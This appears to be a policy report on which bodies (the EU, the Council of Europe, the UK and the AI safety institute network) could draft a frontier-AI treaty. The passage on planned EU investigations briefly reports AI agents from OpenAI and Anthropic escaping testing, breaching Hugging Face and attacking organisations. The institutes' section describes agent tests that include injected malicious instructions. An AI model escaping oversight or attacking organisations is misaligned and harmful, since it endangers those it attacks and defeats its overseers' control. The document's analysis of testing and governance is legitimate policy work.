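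An AI fund could follow the same rule and pay for whatever the treaty required, such as incident response teams, evaluators and tests in local languages. It could also pay for shared chips. A regional pool for running and adapting models can be far smaller than the tens of thousands of chips needed for a frontier training run, and inspectors could monitor one pool more easily than many private data centres. The advisory body estimated that AI capacity-building needs $350 million to $1 billion a year, far less than Reliance's pledge alone, which averages nearly $16 billion a year.

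Wider aims, such as electricity supply and a greater share of the profits from cobalt, belong in other negotiations, because no safety duty depends on them. Some governments would find such a treaty too narrow and stay out. A drafter should accept their absence rather than make the safety rules depend on a general settlement between rich and poor countries.

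## The European Union and the Council of Europe as authors of rules

Whichever state sponsored an AI treaty, its drafters would want wording that others had already tried, and they could draw on two European texts. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is one of the few binding laws with duties written for frontier models. The Council of Europe is a separate organisation to which all 27 EU members also belong. It cannot pass laws but drafts treaties, and its 2024 convention is the first binding treaty on AI.

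### Exporting a rule and negotiating one

A government exports a rule when outsiders follow it without helping to write it. Companies may obey because they want to sell in that government's market and find it cheaper to offer one version of a product everywhere. Other governments may copy the law to save work. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the Brussels Effect. The usual example is the EU's data protection regulation, which took effect in 2018. Brazil and others drew on it for their own laws. In a negotiation, by contrast, other governments help to write the rule and can refuse the result.

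The EU's success at exporting rules is weak evidence that it can negotiate them. Exporting rules requires a rich market and competent officials, and the EU can ignore foreign objections as long as foreign companies would rather comply than leave. To negotiate a treaty, it would have to find out what other governments can accept and make concessions to win their agreement. The EU has power over OpenAI, which would lose European customers by leaving, but much less over the US government, which loses no sales by declining to sign a treaty.

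In 2012 the EU began charging airlines for the carbon they emitted on all flights into and out of its airports. China told its airlines not to take part without permission, the US Congress passed a law that let the government forbid American carriers to comply, and within a year the EU had suspended the charge for intercontinental flights. The UN's aviation agency agreed on a global scheme in 2016, but it was weaker, with airlines mostly buying offsets. European pressure probably helped to start those talks, but the EU could not dictate the outcome.

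The AI Act may not spread beyond the EU as well as the data protection rules did. Bayer (2025), in *A Proposed Scheme for International Diplomacy on AI Governance*, thought the Act was losing support even among EU officials.

### What the EU has already written

The Act presumes that models above its 10²⁵ training threshold pose "systemic risk". The developer of such a model must test it, reduce the risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents to the European Commission, the EU's executive. The Commission can revise the threshold without a new law, and it can apply the same rules to an unusually capable model below the threshold.

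A code of practice fills in the details of the Act. Thirteen independent experts wrote it in under a year, publishing three drafts and taking comments from more than a thousand participants. The code is voluntary, but following it is an accepted way for developers to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025, while Meta refused.

The code's rules on reporting incidents would be especially useful to a treaty drafter. Developers have two days to report that a model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. Separate deadlines look better than the single 72-hour deadline in the sample clause, which is too long for a power cut and too short for an injury whose cause takes a week to trace.

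These rules would need changes before they could work in a treaty. The EU relies on the Commission to update its thresholds and on its court to interpret its rules, but few governments outside Europe would let either do the same for a treaty. The reports also go to the Commission's AI Office. Other governments would want them too, which would reopen the dispute over who may read about flaws in American and Chinese models.

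### The planned investigations

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these rules, with fines of up to 3% of a developer's yearly sales. Its first cases may concern OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face and a similar escape from testing, in which Anthropic's Claude attacked three organisations. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open in December or be delayed until January. As of 6 December it had opened neither. A spokesperson said the Commission had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. According to Bloomberg's sources, it wanted to know more about the breaches and whether they had affected any EU-based organisation.

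The Commission may lack a legal basis to act, because the Act exempts research and both companies were still testing the agents. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reported that lawyers disputed the Act's reach in October. Bloomberg's sources thought the breaches could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. If that argument succeeds, a drafter would have an example of a regulator applying frontier rules to a model before its release. Otherwise, the EU's text has much the same gap as China's rules on generative AI, and a drafter should not copy its scope.

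Officials would also learn from an investigation what developers' logs record, which few treaty drafters know. They could not publish trade secrets, but they could write a better list of the data that an incident report should contain. An investigation would also worsen relations with Washington. In August 2025, President Trump threatened tariffs against countries whose digital rules hurt American technology companies, and a large fine would make it harder for the US government to accept a European draft.

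China has its own reasons to distrust the EU, because most EU members belong to NATO and the Netherlands restricts sales to China of machines that make advanced chips. But the EU has less at stake commercially than the United States or China. Finland's foreign minister, Elina Valtonen, said in *Speech by FM Elina Valtonen at Chatham House, London* that Europe had neither the appetite nor the investment for the frontier race. This also weakens the EU's technical capacity, because most European officials have to learn about frontier models from American companies.

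### How the EU negotiates treaties

The Commission must ask the Council of the EU to authorise treaty talks. This Council is made up of ministers from the member states and is separate from the Council of Europe. The ministers can give the Commission instructions for the talks, and they later decide whether to sign. On most subjects they need the votes of 15 of the 27 states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. Foreign and security policy generally requires unanimity. The European Parliament must also consent to most major agreements before the EU can join them.

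When an agreement could affect common EU rules, only the EU may conclude it. The AI Act therefore lets the Commission speak for 27 countries on much of civilian AI. The main exception is national security. EU law leaves it to each member state, and the Act excludes it along with military and defence uses. A treaty on frontier AI could hardly avoid national security, because governments would want rules on state hacking and on warnings about models that help make weapons. The member states would probably have to negotiate and ratify those parts themselves, and a single parliament could then delay the treaty. In October 2016 the Belgian region of Wallonia delayed the EU's trade agreement with Canada in this way.

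These arrangements suit a sponsor better than a penholder. A penholder may have to rewrite a disputed article overnight, but a Commission negotiator must consult 27 governments before departing from instructions. The Commission has endorsed Finland and Norway's September call for control of frontier models, and France has started its own initiatives, but neither gives the Commission a mandate to negotiate.

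### How the Council of Europe drafted its convention

The Council of Europe's talks on an AI treaty show how the EU performs when other governments can say no. Hoxtell (2025) reconstructed the talks, partly from interviews, in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*. An advisory committee studied whether a treaty was needed from 2019 to 2021, and a new Committee on AI, with a Swiss chair, took over the drafting in 2022. All 46 member states had votes. According to the Council of Europe, eleven other states took part without votes, including the United States, Canada, Japan and five from Latin America.

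The EU was still writing the AI Act and did not want a treaty that contradicted it, so Commission officials slowed the talks until they received a mandate in November 2022. Serious negotiation started the following spring.

By then the governments had moved the drafting into a group that only states could attend. Biometric Update's *NGOs critical of biometrics technology excluded from process* cited a Euractiv report that the secretariat seemed to be under American pressure to close the drafting. Officials told Hoxtell that positions had been leaking and that a closed group would work faster. Campaigners could still comment on drafts, though they had little time, and they helped win a duty to assess AI's effects on human rights. But the committee's terms of reference called for civil society to participate meaningfully. Buchanan and Keohane expect an institution to keep to its declared rules,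 so the closed group counts against the text's legitimacy.

The hardest dispute was over whether the treaty should bind private companies. The Commission wanted it to cover them by default and let states opt out. American negotiators would accept binding rules only for public bodies and their contractors, because Congress had passed no law on private AI that they could rely on. At a meeting in January 2024, the United States, Canada, Israel, Japan and the United Kingdom threatened not to sign a treaty that applied to companies, according to Akin's *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies* (2024).

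The Americans got most of what they wanted on private AI. The convention that the Council of Europe (2024) adopted in May requires each party to "address risks and impacts" from private AI, but lets it choose between applying the convention's principles to companies and taking "other appropriate measures". A party can change its choice at any time. Hoxtell calls this an opt-in, while The Loop's *What the Council of Europe’s new treaty tells us* calls it an opt-out. Either way, a state could join the convention and put few new duties on its developers. PACE, the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly, called the approach to the private sector "a significant loophole".

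The two sides swapped roles on national security. The United States wanted the convention to cover it, to stop governments that abuse human rights from joining while exempting their security services. The Commission had no mandate to agree, because the member states had just insisted on excluding the subject from the AI Act. The convention therefore exempts activities that protect national security and excludes defence entirely.

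EU members held 27 of the 46 votes and the United States held none, yet the United States prevailed on the question of companies because the Europeans badly wanted its signature. European companies would have to obey the AI Act whatever the convention said, so a weaker treaty made little difference within the EU. But the bargain has turned out poorly so far. The Biden administration signed in September 2024, and Hoxtell considers it highly unlikely that the Trump administration will ratify. A drafter who softens a text to please one government would do better to ask in return for something that government can deliver before it leaves office.

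### Signatures and ratifications

The convention is not in force. The Dutch government's Treaty Database entry, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, listed 20 states and the EU as signatories in late October 2026. Only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May 2026. The European Parliament had earlier approved the convention by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

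The convention enters into force only after five ratifications, at least three of them from members of the Council of Europe. The EU's ratification covers 27 countries but counts as only one of the five, and not as one from a member, so the convention still needs four more. Even if all four had come in December 2026, it would not have taken effect until April 2027.

The signatories include the United Kingdom, Canada, Japan and Israel. Of the five Latin American states that joined the talks, only Uruguay has signed. Türkiye belongs to the Council of Europe and has called for a UN convention on AI, but it was not among the signatories either.

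Three parties have declared how they will treat companies under the convention. The EU will apply the convention's principles to them through the AI Act, Norway will also apply the principles, and Ukraine will take "other appropriate measures".

### Whether the convention could become global

Supporters of widening the convention can point out that it already exists, while a new treaty would take years to reach the same stage. Its preamble allows further instruments on specific issues, so a protocol on frontier AI would not need a new parent treaty. Other Council of Europe treaties have also spread beyond the continent. Eight non-European countries signed the organisation's data protection convention, according to *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026), and its Budapest Convention on Cybercrime of 2001 has about 80 parties. Hoxtell reports that Brazil, Chile, Ghana and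 South Korea, among others, have shown interest in observing the organisation's work on AI.

Widening could mean adding members or adding duties, and the procedures differ.

| Route | Who has to agree | What it would add |
|---|---|---|
| Accession | Every existing party, once the convention is in force | Members, but no new duties |
| Amendment | The Council of Europe's ministers and every party | New duties for everyone |
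| Protocol | The ministers and each state that joins | New duties for willing states |

A note from the Council of Europe's treaty office (2025) explains that states that did not take part in drafting the convention can join only after it enters into force, and only if every party consents to inviting them. Any state that had ratified could therefore keep China out. The Council's *Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI)* page makes accession sound easier, describing the treaty as open for signature to non-members whether or not they took part in the drafting.

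China might not want to join the AI convention. The preamble refers to cooperating with states that "share the same values", and some Biden officials saw the convention as a tool in the contest with China, according to Hoxtell. China, India and Russia took no part in negotiating it. India has stayed out of the Budapest Convention on cybercrime partly because it did not help write it. Russia also refused to join and later sponsored the UN cybercrime convention as an alternative. If Europeans presented their AI convention as the world's framework, they might prompt a rival text in the same way.

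A protocol would also have little to build on. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that the convention gives its signatories no duties directed at general-purpose models. The convention asks parties to share information about risks, including those that arise in research, but only "as appropriate" and with no deadline.

One clause of the convention deserves copying. It exempts research on systems not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The exemption therefore depends on how a test could affect outsiders as well as on whether the system is available. If a drafter replaced the reference to human rights with one to unauthorised access or physical harm, the clause would cover the Hugging Face breach.

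Bayer proposes that the EU found a new global organisation to prevent AI catastrophes. Governments and developers would be members, and its terms would not mention human rights, since China and others would dispute them. The European Parliament might object to that omission, but a treaty on incidents can respect rights without mentioning them, and its parties would keep their existing duties. Every EU member state belongs to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has no human rights clause.

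Valtonen, the Finnish minister, would rather have willing countries move quickly and let their standards converge than wait for universal agreement. That would probably produce usable tests sooner, but China and the United States would be free to ignore them.

A global treaty could still use European wording even if it were negotiated outside European institutions. The UN cybercrime convention took many of its offences and investigative powers from the Budapest Convention, even though the UN convention's sponsor had rejected the earlier treaty. A UN committee on AI could likewise borrow the EU code's reporting deadlines and the Council of Europe's clause on testing. The United States and China would find both easier to accept if Europeans did not insist on credit for them.

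## The United Kingdom as convenor and drafter

The United Kingdom left the EU in 2020, so the AI Act does not apply there, and it has no frontier AI law of its own that a treaty drafter could borrow. Its credibility comes instead from its ability to bring together governments that could easily stay away. In November 2023, it got the United States and China to endorse the same declaration on AI safety. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants to repeat this in 2027 through the G20, a group of large economies that includes both countries.

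### Getting rivals into one room

Getting a government to attend a meeting is much easier than drafting a text it would accept over having none. Attending takes a minister a day or two, while an unwelcome clause can bind a country's companies for years. A government may also attend to weaken whatever the others agree, so high attendance is poor evidence of support.

The promises a host makes to get rivals to attend tend to weaken the text. The host keeps the agenda narrow, settles the wording in advance and assures each guest that nobody will embarrass it, so it can hardly produce a demanding draft at the meeting. But hosting does bring some influence, because the host chooses the guests and the agenda and usually writes the first version of the closing statement.

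### The Bletchley summit

The summit grew out of the UK's contacts with AI companies. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that in 2023 Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in Downing Street, where they warned that AI's abilities were accelerating. Sunak invited governments and developers to the summit, held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November.

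The United States had little reason to refuse a close ally, and the Biden administration had policies of its own to promote. It issued an executive order on AI two days before the summit, and Vice-President Kamala Harris used the trip to announce an American safety institute. China had different reasons to attend. The G7 was writing a code of conduct for AI developers without it, and China had published its own proposals for global AI governance two weeks before the summit. By inviting China to Bletchley, the UK treated it as a leading AI power, which was probably worth more to China than anything in the declaration.

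The invitation to China was controversial in Britain. Liz Truss, a former prime minister, wrote to Sunak that no reasonable person would expect China to keep to what it agreed at the summit, the South China Morning Post reported. Chinese officials attended both days, but the hosts left them out of a meeting on safety and security risks. Wu Zhaohui, a vice-minister of science, used the summit to call for open-source access to AI.

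Twenty-eight countries and the EU endorsed the Bletchley Declaration. They agreed to meet again, to identify shared risks and build a scientific understanding of them, and to develop domestic policies, while accepting that these might differ between countries. The declaration placed a strong responsibility for safety on developers but set no duties, thresholds or deadlines. Officials had settled the text beforehand and the UK published it on the first morning of the summit, so ministers had no wording left to negotiate.

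Fewer governments supported a second text, which went further by saying that governments should help test the next generation of models before and after release. Cuéllar (2023), in *The UK AI Safety Summit Opened a New Chapter in AI Diplomacy*, counted China among its supporters, but the chair's statement lists only ten countries and the EU, all of them friendly to the United States. The UK therefore got China to agree that frontier AI was dangerous, but not to support a text about what to do next.

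Cuéllar says the harder questions came up in a closed session with Harris, a few other leaders and company executives. They discussed how to define dangerous capabilities, how to engage China and how to verify that countries comply with what they agreed. All three questions are still open. Before the summit, Chatham House's *The UK AI summit can succeed by generating momentum for effective governance* had predicted a first step but no regulatory framework, which was about right. The meetings continued, several countries founded institutes on the British model, and an international team of scientists began a regular report on AI safety. But China did not sign the ministers' statement at the next summit, in Seoul.

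### What the AI Security Institute can measure

The summit's most useful product for a treaty drafter is the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which Sunak announced that week under its original name, the AI Safety Institute. It inherited a task force with £100 million of initial funding, and by 2025 it had more than 100 technical staff. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) announced another £500 million, but that money also has to pay for cyber defences and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils, so AISI's current budget is harder to determine.

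AISI tests how well frontier models can hack computer systems, among other abilities. Its pre-release evaluations have identified dozens of vulnerabilities, according to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026).

A drafter could base a threshold on hacking tests, for example by requiring developers to report any model that can take over an agreed test network unaided. The clause would have to specify whether the model's safeguards are switched on, whether anybody is defending the network and what access the model has at the start. Otherwise, a developer might get a different result by changing one of these conditions and could claim that its model fell below the threshold.

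The clause would also need frequent revision. If a treaty treated the ability to break into a particular test network as a sign of extreme danger, ordinary models might be able to do it before most parliaments had begun to discuss ratification. The test therefore belongs in an annex that experts can update.

The AI Security Institute can also test Chinese models without Beijing's permission, because many Chinese developers publish the files needed to run them. It found that two recent models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the hacking ability of closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. If a treaty restricted only closed models, anyone could download a model with similar abilities about half a year later.

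The institute is less able to measure whether safeguards work. *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026) wrote to Burnham on 29 November that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems. AISI could therefore help define a dangerous model, but no one can yet write a test that shows a very powerful model is under control.

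### Access that Washington can withdraw

AISI's best evidence comes from models that developers have not yet released. *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy* (Cavanaugh and Singer, 2026) reports that AISI was the only body outside the United States with early access to Anthropic's Mythos models. But AISI has no legal power to demand access to models, so it depends on developers' goodwill.

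In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) reported that the White House wanted to be sure US systems were secure before partners saw the models. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, quoted a blunter reason, "Because they're American companies". The administration reversed itself after 17 days, which The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) described as a sign of a softer American stance on international safety work.

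The companies can also choose to withhold models. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, noted that Anthropic had already declined to submit a model earlier that month. Burnham faced questions about this in the House of Commons.

Losing access for seventeen days did little harm to a testing programme, but it would matter in treaty talks. If the UK were drafting a clause that Washington disliked, the US government could cut off the evidence behind it with a phone call to two companies. British officials would know this as they wrote. China would know it too, and might suspect that the UK had softened the text to keep its access.

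The UK has one source of information of its own, Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London. Parliament could require the company to disclose records held there, although its owner is American. DeepMind's presence also weakens the UK's claim to neutrality, because the UK would be writing rules for one of its most valuable employers.

### From Paris to the Manchester Compact

At the Paris summit of February 2025, the UK and the United States both declined to sign the closing statement, while China signed. British officials said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal properly with national security. That criticism was fair, because governments at the summit had turned from safety towards promoting AI. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* judged that the appetite for significant regulation had waned. American officials objected for a different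 reason, the prospect of too much regulation, but from outside the two refusals looked the same. Appearing to side with Washington makes it harder for a country to carry texts between Washington and Beijing.

The UK was also missing from Finland and Norway's call for control of frontier models. The President of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) listed 22 names on 21 September, including the leaders of Canada, Australia and Germany. France and Japan were absent too, and the call stayed open for others to endorse. The British government does not appear to have given a reason. It may have stayed out because Burnham was about to launch a rival proposal, or because the signatories wanted to explore a new institution that could set standards and enable verification, which was more than Washington would accept.

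Burnham set out the British plan at the UN General Assembly days later, offering the UK as an "honest broker" for "a single set of global principles and standards", according to Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*. In the same speech he called Britain "America's closest ally". Algeria's example showed that an ally can still be a broker, but Algeria had the trust of both sides in the hostage talks, and the UK has not yet shown that it has China's trust.

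Burnham gave more detail on the plan on 30 November, when he told a parliamentary committee that the UK would seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI during its G20 presidency. The compact would be based on four guardrails. The government has published them only as principles, so most of the drafting is still to be done.

| Guardrail | What a clause would have to settle | What the UK can offer |
|---|---|---|
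| People can tell when AI is going wrong and step in | How a developer shows that it can stop a model | Research, but no reliable test |
| Developers share what they know and report incidents quickly | What counts as an incident and who receives the report | Examples from testing, but little experience of regulating developers |
| Independent experts can check how developers manage risks | Which experts, with what access and at what stage | Working tests and the staff to run them |
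| AI serves the public and stays away from bad actors | Which uses and users to restrict | Measurements of what misused models can do |

AISI is due to publish details of proposed international standards before the G20 leaders meet in Miami in mid-December. Reuters' *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) adds that Burnham thinks waiting for the UK's own summit in November 2027 would be too slow.

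In its announcement, the government does not mention a treaty or new duties for AI developers in British law, and only asks companies to be transparent. Its cybersecurity bill would require operators of essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours, a stricter deadline than the 72 hours in the sample clause. But that duty would fall on the organisation attacked, not on the developer of the AI model used in the attack.

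### Whether the G20 would accept a British text

The G20 suits the UK's strengths. The country holding the presidency sets the agenda and circulates the first draft of the leaders' statement, and the members include the United States, China, India and Brazil. But the group works by consensus and has no permanent staff. Most UN members also lack a seat of their own, so Barbados or Zambia would again see the text late.

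According to Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek account of a Politico analysis, Burnham hopes to follow the example of Gordon Brown, who chaired the G20 after the 2008 financial crash. At the London summit in April 2009, G20 leaders created the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial rules without a treaty. The comparison helps the British case in one way, because non-binding standards changed how national regulators treated banks. But in 2009 every large economy was already losing money, and the US government wanted an agreement.

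In 2026 the United States does not seem to want an international AI agreement. A White House official said in September that Washington would press G20 members not to create new AI oversight bodies, as Stan (2026) reported in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*. That position and President Trump's remark that he did not mind guardrails leave some room for a compact that created no body and relied on national institutes. Neither shows that he would accept independent checks on American companies.

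Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that the UK can lead but needs both the United States and China to take part. Burnham has also spoken of a coalition of the willing, which would be easier to assemble. He will probably have to choose between the two approaches by the summer of 2027. Waiting for both powers would lead to a vaguer agreement, while a coalition could agree on firmer standards, but these would bind few frontier developers.

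Researchers at Chatham House (2026) argued in March that coordination on AI was close to impossible for now, and that governments should prepare to act after a crisis. If they are right, a tested British draft would be worth having even if the G20 rejected it, because leaders who wanted an agreement after a crisis would need a text within weeks.

### Pressure from Parliament

More than 125 members of the two houses of the British Parliament support a campaign to have superintelligent AI recognised as a threat to national and global security, according to Ahmed (2026) in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*. The campaign is organised by the group ControlAI, and Luciana Berger, a member of the House of Lords, is a leading supporter. In the campaign's statement, supporters also ask the government to keep its promise of binding rules for the most powerful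 systems. Labour made that promise in its 2024 manifesto, quoted by oliritchie in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, but has not yet kept it.

Some campaigners want a treaty as well. LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) proposed that the UK lead talks on an international ban on developing superintelligence, and cited AISI as proof that the country was well placed to do so. AISI's tests would help, but they cover models that already exist, and a ban would need a definition of superintelligence that inspectors could apply before anyone had built it.

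The supporters make up fewer than one in ten members of Parliament's two houses, so they cannot force a bill through. Their demand for a domestic law may still be their most useful contribution to a British drafter. If companies could sell frontier models in the UK only after AISI had tested them, AISI would have a legal right to test rather than relying on companies' goodwill. Companies could respond by releasing models late in Britain or not at all, and the US government might object. But the UK would be asking other countries to accept a rule it already applied at home, and its officials would know from experience which parts of the rule fail.

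### The role the UK could fill

The UK would be a good convenor and a very good technical adviser. As G20 president, it can also draft a political compact, since the president customarily does the drafting. It should not expect to write a binding treaty, because its alliance with the United States and its reliance on American developers would give China an easy reason to reject the draft.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri argue that AISI is well placed to be an honest broker on highly technical subjects because neither AI superpower created it. The claim is more convincing for AISI's tests than for British diplomacy. AISI's testing software, Inspect, is open source, and institutes in several countries, including the United States, already use it. Chinese officials could run the same tests on Chinese models without sending Britain either the models or the results.

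The UK could therefore offer the standards it publishes before Miami as a technical annex, with test conditions, worked examples and a procedure for updating them. It should invite American and Chinese testers to try the annex on the same open models and publish their disagreements. After the other parties had changed the annex, a chair from a country that neither the US nor China distrusts could attach it to a treaty.

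## The network of AI safety institutes as a technical drafting body

A technical annex written by the UK alone would still look British. But AISI belongs to a network of ten such institutes, which have already tested models together and published joint guidance. A text they all agreed on would be harder to dismiss as one country's, and it would be written by people who run the tests.

These institutes have technical authority, meaning that others accept their judgment on how to measure a model, but they have no mandate to bind a state. Under the Vienna Convention, a state is represented by its head of state or government, its foreign minister or someone it has authorised, and the director of a testing laboratory is normally none of these. Even at home, an institute's findings may have no legal effect. Germany's National Security Council decided in June 2026 to create an institute, and *What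 Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* (Wählisch, 2026) lists what happens when its researchers uncover a serious risk as one of the most consequential choices.

### Ten members and a new name

The United States hosted the network's first meeting, in San Francisco in November 2024, and was its first chair, according to DataGuidance's *Departments of Commerce and State launch International Network of AI Safety Institutes*. The other members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the UK. The membership was the same in July 2026, and China has never been a member. Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Celebrates the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) reported that delegates pledged $11 million at that meeting, but the money was for research on deepfakes and fraud. The network seems to have no budget of its own, so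 each institute presumably pays for its own work.

In June 2025 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It still had to test models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, but now also had to guard American companies against burdensome foreign regulation, which could include an international annex on testing. CAISI then did not take part in the network's next joint exercise, which the other nine members published in July.

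The United States hosted the network again in December, when members met in San Diego and removed "safety" from its name. It is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), and the UK coordinates it. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The new name probably also made it easier for the Trump administration to stay. Two months later, CAISI (2026) promised to "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network. Every national body advocates for its country's interests, but few announce it, and a Chinese diplomat could quote the promise to dispute claims that the network is neutral.

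The United States has continued to influence the network's methods since the change of mission. The network's guidance builds on a draft from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent agency. The July 2025 exercise used a hacking test that CAISI had adapted, even though no Americans took part.

### What the joint tests found

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes ran its first joint exercise in autumn 2024. The American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on school mathematics, reading comprehension and general knowledge in 14 languages. Leading models already scored near the maximum on some of these tests, but the network wanted to learn how to run a joint test rather than to learn about the model. The three teams met weekly and recorded the settings and prompts they chose. TechRepublic's *UK, US, EU Authorities Gather in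 San Francisco to Discuss AI Safety* reported that minor differences in method can affect the results. Even a mathematics test therefore needs detailed instructions if two countries are to rely on each other's scores.

The second exercise, in February 2025, tested whether safeguards hold in ten languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how Singapore gave two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, translated prompts about crime, privacy and copyright. On average, human annotators found 85% of one model's answers acceptable and 74% of the other's. Repeated runs in English and Japanese were consistent enough for the organisers to rely on a single run.

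Scoring the answers was harder. Human annotators and a third AI model both graded them, and they disagreed on 19% of the Japanese answers and 15% of the Telugu ones. Annotators also disagreed with each other. A French annotator and an English one read similar answers about disabling copyright protection, and only the French one thought the answer gave usable instructions. Canadian testers objected that a prompt about T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* could not test for copyright violation in Canada, where the copyright had expired. An annex that used this prompt would have to specify whose copyright law applied.

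The third exercise moved on to agents. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports two sets of tests. Singapore led the first, which tested two models with simulated tools on 156 tasks in each of nine languages. The tasks involved fraud or leaks of sensitive information. An agent passed if it refused a malicious request, ignored a malicious instruction hidden in a file, or completed an ordinary task safely. The better model passed 46% of the time and the other 23%.

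An agent could also fail these tests by botching an ordinary task, so the scores do not measure danger alone. The Canadian testers saw agents working in Farsi start harmful tasks but fail to finish them because they could not use the tools. The testers expected these agents to become less safe as their Farsi improved. If a treaty relied on this pass rate, a clumsy agent and a dangerous one could get the same score. Annotators also needed to agree on what counted as harm. They disagreed, for instance, about whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without anonymising it.

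The UK led the second set, on hacking. Its institute, the Australian one and the EU's AI Office ran two open models on 119 puzzles in which an agent must find a hidden piece of text. They fixed the number of attempts, the length of each attempt, the agent's tools and the randomness of its output, then varied these one at a time. Most changes made little difference. The choice of puzzles mattered far more, so whoever selects an annex's test tasks would have more influence than whoever sets its technical parameters.

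In the easier set of puzzles, each model solved roughly half of the puzzles on some attempts but not on others, so a treaty clause about what a model "can" do has to specify the number of attempts. One puzzle's instructions misnamed a file, which caused four of ten attempts to fail. A similar mistake in a treaty's tests could put a dangerous model below the threshold, so somebody would have to read the logs before accepting a low score.

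### Three jobs the institutes could do

The institutes could lead the drafting of a whole agreement, write a technical annex to it, or advise the negotiators. They are best suited to writing the annex. Diplomats would write an article requiring developers to test certain models before release, and the article would refer to the institutes' annex for the tests, conditions and scoring rules.

The Chemical Weapons Convention has a procedure for keeping such an annex up to date. Its annex lists the chemicals that inspectors watch most closely, and a technical change to the list is approved if the treaty's executive council recommends it and no member objects within 90 days. In November 2019 the members added the Novichok nerve agents, 20 months after attackers used one in the English city of Salisbury. An annex on AI would need a faster procedure, since several generations of models can appear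 in 20 months.

The table shows how the work could be divided.

| Part of the agreement | What institutes could do | What governments would decide |
|---|---|---|
| Test methods | Write them, as an annex | Which models developers must test, and when |
| Capability thresholds | Measure what models can do and draft options for the annex | How much risk to accept |
| Incident categories | Draft the categories, with worked examples | Who reports, to whom and how soon |
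| Duties, enforcement and entry into force | Advise on what outsiders can check | The wording |

Thresholds are the hardest part to divide between engineers and negotiators. An institute can establish that a model breaks into a test network in three attempts out of ten. But whether a company may release such a model depends on how much risk a society will accept, and engineers have no special right to decide that. They could instead give negotiators several possible thresholds and show which existing models each would cover.

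Defining incident categories requires evidence about how both agents and attackers behave. Singapore AISI and Korea AISI (2026) followed up the July exercise by testing how agents expose sensitive data in routine use, with no attacker involved. A definition that required malicious intent would exclude such leaks.

As advisers, the institutes would answer negotiators' questions, such as whether a developer's logs could prove that a rule had been broken. This job is the easiest to start because the institutes would not have to agree with one another. But a delegation would probably bring its own country's experts, and most countries have no institute. As penholder, the institutes would also have to write the last row of the table. They know no more about that subject than other civil servants do, and their governments would instruct them on it anyway.

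The network has already produced a small sample of a possible annex. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is the network's first agreed guidance, completed in July, 20 months after the founding meeting. A drafter could turn much of it into treaty language by replacing "should" with "shall". It advises outside testers to hold back 20–30% of the test questions for the final run, to record whether the model's safeguards were on, and to check whether the model found the answers online.

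The guidance covers only automatically graded tests, mostly of capability. It excludes agents, attempts to defeat safeguards, and studies of whether a model helps people do things they otherwise could not, such as making a pathogen. It also leaves out how to interpret results, so it doesn't address thresholds. A treaty on frontier AI would need most of what the guidance leaves out. The institutes probably started with what they could agree on, and UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) promises further guidance with particular attention to agents. If the members can agree on how to test agents, they will have a much stronger claim to write an annex.

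The institutes are further from agreement on what to publish. Describing a test method in full lets others check it, but may also show them how to get dangerous help from a model. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists this trade-off among the questions that members had not settled by February 2026. An annex could keep the most sensitive test questions secret, but China would be unlikely to accept a secret test held by ten institutes when its own is excluded.

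### Objections to the network

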